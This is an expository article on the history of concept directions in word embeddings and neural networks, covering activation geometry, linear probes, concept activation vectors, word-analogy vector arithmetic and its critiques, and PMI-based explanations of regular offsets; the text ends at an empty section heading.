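# Concept directions in word vectors and neural networks before the circuits program

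## Neurons, directions and labelled concepts

A concept direction is a direction in a machine learning system's vector space that a researcher finds from examples and treats as standing for a human concept, such as gender or striped texture. In language processing, the space is often one of word embeddings, where each word has one fixed list of numbers that a program learns from the words occurring near it in a large body of text. In a neural network, it is the space of values that one layer computes. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers in language processing, computer vision and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) developed several methods for finding such directions, mostly in separate communities. Two historical questions about these methods are how far they made the direction, rather than the single neuron, a familiar unit of analysis, and what researchers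 took from them when they turned to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

The methods share a small amount of geometry, and nearly all of it fits in two dimensions.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes activations as vectors of unitless numbers that people cannot readily interpret. This practical difficulty motivates the research on concept directions.

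If the numbers in the list serve as coordinates, the activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and its value is one coordinate. A direction is an arrow of length one, and it usually mixes many axes with different weights. In a layer with two neurons, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the neurons themselves, and the arrows between them mix the two. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the circuits program, also uses "direction" to mean a linear combination of the neurons in a layer.

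### Dot product, projection and cosine

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their coordinates pairwise and adds up the results. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4 on some input, so the activation is (3, 4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The dot product of the activation with this direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, a weighted sum that differs from the value of either neuron.

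The sum is also 5 for the activations (7, 1), where it is 4.2 + 0.8, and (−1, 7), where it is −0.6 + 5.6. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see 3, 7 and −1 on the three inputs and would have no reason to group them.

The dot product of an activation with a vector of length one is the activation's projection onto that vector's direction, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. For example, the projection of (5, 0) onto (0.6, 0.8) is 3. Multiplying the direction by 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), the part of the activation that lies along it. The remainder, (3.2, −2.4), has a projection of zero onto the direction.

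The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but the first has a cosine of 1 with (0.6, 0.8) and the second has a cosine of 0.6. Doubling an activation doubles its projection onto a direction but leaves its cosine with that direction unchanged. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) first scales every word vector to length one, so the dot product of two word vectors equals their cosine.

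### The perpendicular of a linear classifier

A common way to get a direction from labelled examples is to train a linear classifier on their activations. The classifier computes a score, w · a + b, where a is the activation, w holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant. It assigns the input to one group if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. Training adjusts w and b to make these assignments match the labels as closely as possible. The points with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more.

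The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. If p and q both lie on it, then w · p + b = 0 and w · q + b = 0. Subtracting gives w · (p − q) = 0, so any step within the boundary is at right angles to w. With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the points (2, 1) and (−2, 4) both lie on the boundary. The step between them is (4, −3), and w · (4, −3) = 12 − 12 = 0. Dividing w by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction used above. The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5 on this direction, and points on the boundary have a projection of 2, so the activation lies 3 units beyond the boundary on the positive side.

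Researchers take this perpendicular as the direction of the concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) adds the qualification "up to a sign", since swapping the labels of the two groups reverses the direction. Researchers can also find a direction without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of one group from the average of the other. The two methods may give different directions for the same examples.

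The direction along which a concept contributes to an activation can differ from the direction that best recovers it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose contributions are not perpendicular. "Cat" contributes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so an input with 2 units of "cat" and 5 of "happy" has the activation (5, 4). Projecting this activation onto the "cat" direction gives 5 instead of 2, because part of "happy" points the same way. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", and its dot product with the activation is 5 − 3 = 2, the correct amount. Adding more "cat" to the activation would still mean moving it along (1, 0).

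### Why the unit matters

A layer has a finite number of neurons, so anyone who has the model can list them and study them one at a time. But even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, so someone has to find the ones worth studying. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* acknowledged that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

Researchers nevertheless look beyond neurons because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. A mixed neuron of this kind can arise from the choice of axes alone, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show with a rotation. Let one concept lie along the first neuron and a second concept along the second neuron, and then rotate both directions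 by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, and projecting onto them recovers both concepts without loss. Someone who inspected the neurons would report a muddle where the directions are perfectly clean. (A network may also represent more concepts than it has neurons, and then no rotation can give each concept its own axis.)

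Whether a layer's axes deserve special attention depends on how the layer works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow are multiplied by its inverse, the model gives the same outputs even though the coordinates have changed. No single coordinate therefore has a meaning of its own, and a researcher who wants a gender direction has to construct one, for instance from the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The same change of coordinates doesn't work in a layer that applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), and applying it along rotated axes would give a different result. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a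 layer a privileged basis. They argue that it makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. They use "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis, although the word is commonly used for any coordinate.

Researchers still disagree about how strong the incentive is in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) contrasts the view that concepts favour individual neurons with experiments in which random directions looked just as interpretable.

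### Who supplies the concept

The methods that produced concept directions from 2013 to 2020 are supervised in the sense that a person chooses the concept and supplies the examples that define it. This is true even when the vectors were learned without labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, used an embedding from word2vec, a program that learns word vectors only from which words occur together. They specified gender afterwards, using word pairs such as she–he and mother–father, whose definitions differ mainly in gender.

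*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept such as "curly" by a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures, and trains a classifier to separate an image network's activations for these pictures from its activations for random ones. Some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. None of the concepts tested on the two standard networks was among the labels of the photographs that those networks had been trained on. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from one vector space to another. The axes of the first space are the quantities that the machine computes, such as pixels and neurons, and the axes of the second are concepts that people understand. They call an interpretation linear when this function is linear.

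This arrangement lets an analyst ask about almost any concept without retraining the network, but the analyst must judge whether the resulting vector is meaningful. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, and they reject vectors whose results do not hold up over repeated training runs. Even a stable vector may represent the wrong concept. If every striped object in the example set is an animal, the classifier may separate animals from other things, and *Probing the Probes* warns that users may then assume too readily that they have captured the concept they intended. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language networks, notes that the need for labelled data also limits the analysis to concepts that someone defined in advance.

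The opposite error is to conclude from a failed classifier that the network lacks the concept. *FastCAV* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a model has not adequately learned a concept if the concept's pictures cannot be separated from others. Shi and colleagues give a small counterexample in which two rare features share a single number, the first adding 1 to it and the second subtracting 1. The best linear reading of that number explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly, because it errs only when both are present.

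Unsupervised methods, such as the sparse autoencoder, look for directions without starting from a list of concepts. They learn a large set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from only a few of them. People then inspect the directions and try to say what, if anything, each one stands for.

### Reading, measuring an effect, and changing

Given a concept's direction, a researcher can read the concept from an activation by projecting the activation onto that direction, as in the examples above. An accurate reading shows that information about the concept is available in the layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the claim that later layers use the information to produce the output, and they find that the literature often conflates the two.

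To measure a concept's effect on the output, Kim and colleagues use a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score of a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activation moves along the concept direction. It equals the dot product of the direction with the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each neuron. The activation (3, 4) again gives 5 along (0.6, 0.8). If the output rises by 4 for each unit of the first neuron and falls by 3 for each unit of the second, the directional derivative is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A small change in the concept therefore has no effect on the output, even though the activation has a large component along the concept direction.

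A researcher can also change the activation, then run the rest of the network and observe the output. Adding 2 units of the direction to (5, 0) gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the reading from 3 to 5. Removing the direction gives (3.2, −2.4) and a reading of zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors of words like "nurse" that are gender-neutral by definition.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that a direction can read a concept accurately from a model's activations and still have little effect on its output. They fitted directions for people's birth years to 8,000 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. Ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, read the birth years with an error of 0.067, on a scale where the years have a variance of one. The researchers then gave the model one person's name, replaced the activation's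 component along this direction with that of a person born in a different decade, and compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's. The error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. Ridge regression, which also penalises large weights, read the years less accurately (0.25) but cut the replacement error to 7.1. A direction trained for the replacement itself reached 6.4.

The failure comes from how the fit sets its weights. Along each principal component (an axis of variation in the data), the weight is the covariance with the birth year divided by the sum of the variance along that axis and a penalty term. In ordinary least squares the penalty is zero, so where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny and even an accidental covariance produces a large weight. The fitted direction then tilts towards these axes, which may not affect the output. Some of the accuracy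 in reading the birth year from Llama may be overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues scored the fit on the same 8,000 prompts that produced it, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But least squares failed in the same way on a toy transformer where their data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance in which examples were chosen cannot be the whole cause.

### The cases in order of date

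In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported regular differences between the vectors of related words, and Szegedy and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in image networks. In 2016, Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes for hidden layers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues published their gender direction in July. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues again compared neurons with random directions, and Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020.

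## Word analogies solved by vector arithmetic

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?". In 2013, researchers found that they could often answer such questions by adding and subtracting word vectors. The method assumes that pairs of words with the same relation have roughly the same offset (the difference between their two vectors), so adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" should give a vector close to the one for "queen". Forty years earlier, psychologists had proposed this geometry as a model of human reasoning.

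### The parallelogram model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated a set of concepts as points in a space with several dimensions. For animals, the axes were size, ferocity and likeness to humans. Four animals form the analogy "A is to B as C is to D" if the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, which makes the four points the corners of a parallelogram. Given A, B and C, the ideal answer lies at C + (B − A). In two dimensions, if A is at (8, 1), B at (4, 2) and C at (6, 7), the ideal answer is at (2, 8).

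There may be no animal at the ideal point, so the theory concerns choices among the available animals. The further an animal is from the ideal point, the less likely people are to choose it. A stronger version also specifies how fast the probability falls, using a negative exponential function. Rumelhart and Abrahamson found support for both versions in two experiments in which people ranked the possible answers.

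### Analogies in vectors learned from text

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig applied the arithmetic to words in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word while updating an internal state. The network was trained to predict the next word, not to solve analogies.

The resemblance to the 1973 model does not show that the idea came from it. A companion paper by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, cites a 1986 article by Rumelhart but not the 1973 one on analogies.

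An analogy question has the form a : a\* :: b : b\*, where b\* is the hidden word. The method computes the vector b − a + a\*, takes its cosine with the vector of every vocabulary word except the three in the question, and returns the word with the highest cosine. For "big is to biggest as small is to what?", it computes small − big + biggest, and the correct answer is "smallest". Levy and Goldberg (2014) named this method 3CosAdd in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*.

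Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested vector arithmetic on 8,000 grammar questions, which later papers call the MSR set after Microsoft Research. The questions cover adjectives (good is to best as smart is to smartest), nouns (dog is to dog's as cat is to cat's) and verbs (work is to worked as accept is to accepted). Training the recurrent network on 320 million words had taken about eight weeks on a single processor. Using its vectors, with 640 numbers per word, the method answered 35% of the MSR questions correctly, according to Mikolov and colleagues.

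The companion paper introduced two simpler models, which became the word2vec program. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, and skip-gram uses each word to predict its neighbours. Neither has the non-linear hidden layer that made earlier networks slow, so both can learn from much more text.

It also introduced a larger test, the Google set. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations and combined the pairs within each relation into 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 are grammatical. A list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions, so there are far more questions than separate facts. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so synonyms count as errors.

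Trained on the same text with 640 numbers per word, the recurrent network scored 9% on the semantic questions and 36% on the grammatical ones, while skip-gram scored 55% and 59%. The best model, a skip-gram with 1,000 numbers per word trained on 6 billion words of news, scored 65.6% overall. The vocabulary had up to a million words, so guessing would have scored close to zero.

Mikolov and colleagues also tried averaging the offsets from ten example pairs instead of using one, which raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points. The words in a single pair, such as France and Paris, differ in many ways besides the intended one, and averaging presumably cancels some of the other differences.

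### Three cosines added together

The arithmetic suggests that the method finds the relation in one pair and applies it to another word. Levy and Goldberg showed that the same computation has a plainer description. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had scaled all their vectors to length one, so dot products between words are again cosines. For a candidate x, the cosine with the computed vector is

cos(x, b − a + a\*) = (x · b − x · a + x · a\*) / ‖b − a + a\*‖.

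The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The method therefore returns the word with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*).

In this form, the formula contains no offset, and the method looks for a word similar to b and a\* and dissimilar to a.

The rewriting explains some of the method's errors. For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returns Mosul, a large Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. The cosines of the word2vec vectors are as follows.

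| Candidate | With England | With London | With Baghdad | England − London + Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 | 0.654 |

Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, and less similar to London, as expected for a country. These two differences reflect the relation, but they add up to only 0.034 in Iraq's favour. Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is 0.124 greater than Iraq's, so Mosul scores higher.

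To balance them, Levy and Goldberg replaced the sum with a product, a method they named 3CosMul:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. Multiplying is equivalent to adding logarithms, which enlarges differences between small cosines and shrinks differences between large ones. With the cosines above, Iraq scores 0.736 and Mosul 0.691. In the experiments, however, they first shifted the cosines of embeddings into the range from 0 to 1 to avoid negative values. Applying that step to the table's cosines puts Mosul ahead again, at about 0.87 to Iraq's 0.83. The example is therefore more useful for explaining the idea than for showing the method's effect on embeddings, where the gain was modest.

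Levy and Goldberg ran the methods on two kinds of vectors built from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. One kind came from word2vec, with 600 numbers per word. They called the other kind explicit because each coordinate stands for one context, such as the word "tut" immediately after the target word. The coordinate's value measures how much more often the target word occurs in that context than chance would predict, with negative values set to zero. The explicit vectors have hundreds of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero, and are built without a neural network.

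### Matching the direction alone

3CosAdd rewards a candidate for lying near b, whatever the offset. A more direct test of the idea that a relation is a direction would ignore nearness and return the word x for which the offset x − b has the highest cosine with a\* − a. Levy and Goldberg named this method PairDirection. They left out questions with words that occurred fewer than 100 times in Wikipedia, so 7,118 MSR questions and 19,258 Google questions remained. They obtained these scores:

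| Method | Vectors | MSR set | Google set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairDirection | word2vec | 9.26% | 14.51% |
| PairDirection | explicit | 0.66% | 0.75% |
| 3CosAdd | word2vec | 53.98% | 62.70% |
| 3CosAdd | explicit | 29.04% | 45.05% |
| 3CosMul | word2vec | 59.09% | 66.72% |
| 3CosMul | explicit | 56.83% | 68.24% |

With word2vec vectors, matching only the direction loses more than three quarters of the correct answers. Many words lie in roughly the same direction from b as a\* lies from a, and most of them have little to do with b. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", Levy and Goldberg expect PairDirection to find female people who need not be royal. The scores of 9.26% and 14.51% are far above chance in a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the direction of the offset carries information about the relation. But most of 3CosAdd's success depends on staying close to b.

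PairDirection did better at ranking a short list of candidates than at searching the vocabulary. The SemEval task is to rank given word pairs by how well they fit one of 79 semantic relations, such as the one between a person and the object that marks their role (king and crown, police and badge). The words in each pair are already related, so nearness matters less. With word2vec vectors, PairDirection scored 44.77% and 3CosAdd 38.49%. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used PairDirection for this set and 3CosAdd for the grammar questions. Their paper didn't mention that they used different methods, but Levy and Goldberg confirmed it by corresponding with them.

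Under 3CosMul, the explicit vectors do about as well on analogies as word2vec's. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the neural method preserves patterns already present in the counts of which words occur together. Later mathematical explanations of the offsets start from these counts.

Explicit vectors also make it unusually easy to see how a concept is spread over coordinates. The vector for "king" has 51,409 non-zero contexts, and the three with the highest values are all names of monarchs. To see what "woman" and "queen" share, Levy and Goldberg multiplied their vectors coordinate by coordinate and listed the largest products. Most of these were rare names of historical queens, while the most frequent shared contexts included "she", "her" and many common women's names. Although each coordinate has a plain meaning, no single one means "female", and the concept appears only as a pattern across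 many coordinates.

The errors also suggest a dependence on nearness. Wrong answers to verb questions were over ten times more likely to be the right verb in the wrong form than a different verb in the right form. With word2vec vectors, 39% of the errors were wrong words given as the answer to at least ten questions about the same relation. "Fresno", for example, was wrongly given as the answer to 82 questions about cities and states.

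### Allowing the question words as answers

If 3CosAdd relies so much on nearness to b, much of its success may depend on the rule that excludes b from the answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested this with skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. When the three words in the question were allowed as answers, the word nearest to b − a + a\* was b itself in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. A sum like king − man + woman therefore usually lands nearest to its starting word, king. Linzen acknowledges that a person answering the question would also rule out the three words, but he argues that building this rule into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry of the space.

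He then ran baselines that ignore some or all of the offset. The simplest returns the nearest neighbour of b, ignoring a and a\*. It scored .70 on singular-to-plural noun questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored .45. The plural of a noun is often the word closest to it, so a space can score well on these questions if singular and plural are close together, even if the offsets between them are irregular.

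Plurals were the extreme case. Over all 14 categories, 3CosAdd scored .60 on the space with a window of five words on either side, .36 above the nearest-neighbour baseline and .29 above a baseline that looks for a word similar to both a\* and b and excludes only a. The offset therefore contributed a substantial part of the average score, but its share varied so much between categories that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how regular the offsets are.

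Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from Chicago to Illinois equals the offset from Stockton to California, reversing it should lead from the states to the cities with the same accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from .69 to .17 on US cities and from .90 to .53 on the capitals of well-known countries. The average fall was .11. Linzen points out that many cities share a state, so their offsets to it cannot all be equal. The scoring also lowers accuracy on cities because it accepts only one city per question. Neither reason explains the fall for capitals, since each country in that list should have just one. Across categories, the change in 3CosAdd's accuracy after reversal correlated at .72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline. Much of the difference between the two directions thus comes from how crowded the words' neighbourhoods are.

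The Google set's overall score is harder to interpret because its questions are spread unevenly across relations. By Linzen's count, 7,497 of the 8,869 semantic questions are about capitals or US cities. Only 506 are about gender, the relation in the best-known example.

In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) extended the test to vectors for whole sentences, including those of BERT, an early transformer model. They kept the exclusion rule despite his criticism, so the three given items could not be answers. They built many of their questions by putting words from the Google set into templates, such as "They are going down to Chandler when they get cold", with "Arizona" as the matching word. They found that sentence models differ substantially in how well they reflect such regularities.

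### A broader set of relations

The Google set covers 14 relations, so it might overstate how well a method works if the method suits those relations. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published in 2016, covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations fall into four types: inflection (such as plurals and verb forms), derivation (such as adding a prefix to form a new word), encyclopedic knowledge (such as capitals and animal sounds) and relations between word meanings (such as synonyms and antonyms).

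With vectors from GloVe, another widely used method for learning word vectors from co-occurrence, accuracy varies widely by type of relation. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran 3CosAdd on these vectors with the question words excluded as answers, as is usual. Accuracy was .645 on inflection, .281 on encyclopedic relations, .167 on derivation and .080 on relations between word meanings. When they allowed the question words as answers, accuracy fell to .224 on inflection and .008 on relations between word meanings.

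Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers can also lower the score, though it rarely does. On encyclopedic relations, word2vec scored .198 with the exclusion and .203 without it. Removing the exclusion can raise the score only if it had sometimes ruled out the correct word, as would happen if two countries in a question shared a language.

It is also open to dispute what a high score would mean. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, observe that both the Google set and BATS consist largely of questions about word forms, which do not represent human analogical reasoning well. Someone told that "try" goes with "trying" can match the made-up verb "zoop" with "zooping" without knowing what it means. This objection matters more for claims about reasoning than for whether a vector space has regular directions, since a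 direction for the past tense would still be a regular direction.

### Measuring the offsets themselves

The critics had shown that the test was flawed, but this left open whether the vectors contain regular offsets. Fournier and colleagues worked out why the test goes wrong, then measured the offsets without it.

Let oₐ be the offset a\* − a and o_b the offset b\* − b. Apart from a scaling factor, the correct answer's score under 3CosAdd is

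(b + oₐ) · b\* = b · b\* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b.

The product b · b\* measures how similar the two words of the second pair are, and oₐ · o_b measures how well the offsets agree, which is what the test was meant to measure. The remaining product, oₐ · b, does not involve the answer. Using word2vec vectors and the relations in BATS, Fournier and colleagues found that the similarity within the second pair was the largest of the three quantities. The agreement between offsets was always positive on average but almost always smaller.

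The same algebra explains why b tends to win when it is not excluded as an answer. For vectors of length one, the correct word beats b only if oₐ · o_b is greater than 1 − cos(b, b\*), which equals half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore exceed 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Average cosines between real offsets are well below this, even for inflection. Fournier and colleagues also reject the explanation that the offset is too short to leave b's neighbourhood. The offsets are about as long as the word vectors, but they often point in somewhat different directions.

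A cosine below 0.5 may still reflect a real regularity, so Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures that do not involve searching for an answer. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all pairs with the same relation. A score of 1 means all the offsets are parallel, and a score of 0 means they have no common direction on average.

Similar offsets across word pairs don't by themselves show that the vectors encode the relation between the words. If the vectors of countries lie close together in one part of the space and those of capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing. That direction separates the two categories but doesn't lead from France to Paris in particular.

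The pairing consistency score tests for the stronger property. Fournier and colleagues keep the first words of a relation's pairs in place and shuffle the second words, so that France may go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. They compute the cosine for each pair of true offsets and each pair of shuffled offsets. The score is the area under the ROC curve for separating the two groups by cosine, averaged over fifty shuffles. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true offsets exceeds one from the shuffled offsets. A score of .5 means that the true pairing makes no difference, and 1 means perfect separation.

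For GloVe, the two scores and the accuracy of 3CosAdd compare as follows:

| Relation type in BATS | 3CosAdd, question words excluded | 3CosAdd, question words allowed | Offset concentration | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | .645 | .224 | .345 | .860 |
| Derivation | .167 | .022 | .237 | .710 |
| Encyclopedic | .281 | .122 | .255 | .623 |
| Word meaning | .080 | .008 | .004 | .550 |

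Fournier and colleagues conclude that word embeddings encode linguistic regularities, despite the flaws of the analogy test. The evidence is strong for inflection, fair for derivation, and much weaker for encyclopedic relations (facts about the world). For synonyms and antonyms, the results barely exceed chance. In word2vec vectors, pairing consistency was .851 for inflection but only .559 for encyclopedic relations.

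Their control experiments show that a common direction arises easily. Real encyclopedic pairs in word2vec had an offset concentration of .198. Shuffling the second words within each relation lowered it only to .170, and pairing unrelated words from mismatched categories of the same type raised it to .260. It dropped to zero only when both words of each pair were random. Pairing consistency was within about .001 of .5 in all the controls, as expected.

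"The direction of a relation" can therefore mean either a common offset from one category to another or a common offset that also pairs the words consistently. The common offset is enough to tell capitals from countries, but finding the capital of a given country also requires consistent pairing, and the vectors have little of it for encyclopedic relations.

The embeddings also rank differently on the new score, pairing consistency. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which draws on a knowledge graph as well as text, scored only .360 on inflection with 3CosAdd, against .686 for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was the highest of the six embeddings tested, at .924. The fixed input vectors of two transformer models also had consistent pairings for inflection (.821 for BERT and .651 for GPT-2), but showed almost no consistency for word meaning (.517 and .508).

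Fournier and colleagues warn that a concept direction averaged from several pairs can look far more representative than the agreement between individual pairs justifies. The mean of N offsets, each scaled to length one, points in the direction with the highest average cosine to those offsets. That average equals √(1/N + (N − 1)/N × C), where C is the offset concentration. With fifty pairs and a concentration of zero, it is still 0.14, because each offset is part of the mean with which it is compared. With a concentration of 0.295, the value for inflection in word2vec, it is about 0.56.

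### The same arithmetic in image generators

Researchers soon found similar analogies in image models. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite the king and queen example and report looking for similar structure in their own model. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. They did the arithmetic on the generator's input list, treated as a vector. In one example, also described in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), the vector for "man with glasses", minus "man without glasses", plus "woman without glasses", produces a picture of a woman with glasses.

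As with words, single examples were unreliable, and Radford and colleagues got consistent results when they averaged three input vectors per concept. Doing the arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap because the faces do not line up. They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding portions of it to random inputs turned the generated faces. The word test's exclusion rule has no equivalent here, since the generator draws whatever the computed vector specifies instead of searching for the nearest existing answer. However, the evidence is a set of selected pictures, and Radford and colleagues report no success rate.

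In a separate experiment on the same kind of model, Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activations of one generator layer, whether a location lay on a window. They then switched off every feature map (a set of neurons that repeat the same computation across the image) that had a positive weight in the classifier, 200 in total. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and replaced them with other objects, such as doors, though image quality got worse. The classifier's weights define a direction, but Radford and colleagues used them to choose which feature maps to remove.

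*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) describes a version with many more examples. A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short vector and to rebuild the image from it. The experiment derived a vector for eyeglasses from 1,000 photographs of faces with eyeglasses and 1,000 without, chosen at random from a labelled collection, and a vector for smiling in the same way. Adding a multiple of the smiling vector to an unsmiling man's vector made him smile, and larger multiples made the smile more pronounced. Subtracting it from a smiling woman's vector closed her mouth and left the rest of her face much the same.

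## Why word vectors have regular offsets

No one trained word2vec to solve analogies, so its regular offsets must come from the way the network learns, the text, or both. Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors can do about as well on analogies without a neural network, which suggests that the offsets come from the text. Most theories therefore start from co-occurrence counts, which they express as pointwise mutual information (PMI).

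### From probability ratios to offsets

PMI compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. For a word w and a context word c,

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)],

where p(c | w) is the probability of finding c in a small window around w. If c makes up 1% of all text but 4% of the words near w, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. It is negative if c is rarer near w than elsewhere.

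In 2014, Pennington, Socher and Manning, who developed GloVe, proposed that a relation between two words corresponds to a ratio of co-occurrence probabilities. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, uses the ratio p(c | king) / p(c | queen), where p(c | king) is the probability of finding the word c near "king". This ratio is around 1 for neutral context words like "sleep" and "food", and moves away from 1 for words like "he", "dress" and "Elizabeth". The ratio for "man" and "woman" should follow the same pattern. Suppose "she" makes up 0.2% of the words near "king", 2% near "queen", 0.4% near "man" and 4% near "woman". "She" is then half as common near "king" as near "man", and half as common near "queen" as near "woman", but both ratios are 0.1.

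Subtracting two PMI values for the same context word cancels p(c):

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)].

In the example this is log 0.1, about −2.3, for both pairs. If the two ratios agree for every context word, the row of PMI values for "king" minus the row for "queen" equals the row for "man" minus the row for "woman". Vectors that consist of complete PMI rows then have identical offsets. (Levy and Goldberg set negative values to zero, so their vectors only approximate this.)

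Word2vec's vectors have a few hundred numbers instead of one per context word. Levy and Goldberg supplied the missing step in a second paper of 2014, about skip-gram with negative sampling, which learns to tell observed word pairs from randomly drawn ones. It gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a context. With enough dimensions, training reaches its optimum when

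w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k,

where k is the number of random pairs per observed pair. The network is then factorising the PMI matrix, which means writing it as a product of two smaller tables of vectors. The constant log k cancels in a subtraction, so c · (king − queen) = c · (man − woman) for every context vector c. The difference between the two offsets is therefore perpendicular to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector meets that condition, and the offsets are equal. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove this and its converse, that equal offsets imply equal ratios.

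The assumptions hold only approximately. Real ratios vary a great deal from one context word to another. PMI is undefined for two words that never occur together, because it would be the logarithm of zero. Most seriously, the factorisation can't be exact, since a product of vectors with 300 coordinates has a rank of at most 300, far below that of a PMI matrix for a whole vocabulary. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, measured an average error of 17% in vectors that they fitted to PMI. The formula that selects an analogy's answer contains six dot products, and the best answer usually scores only slightly higher than the second best. The method still works, although errors of this size could have ruined it.

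### How the offsets survive the approximation

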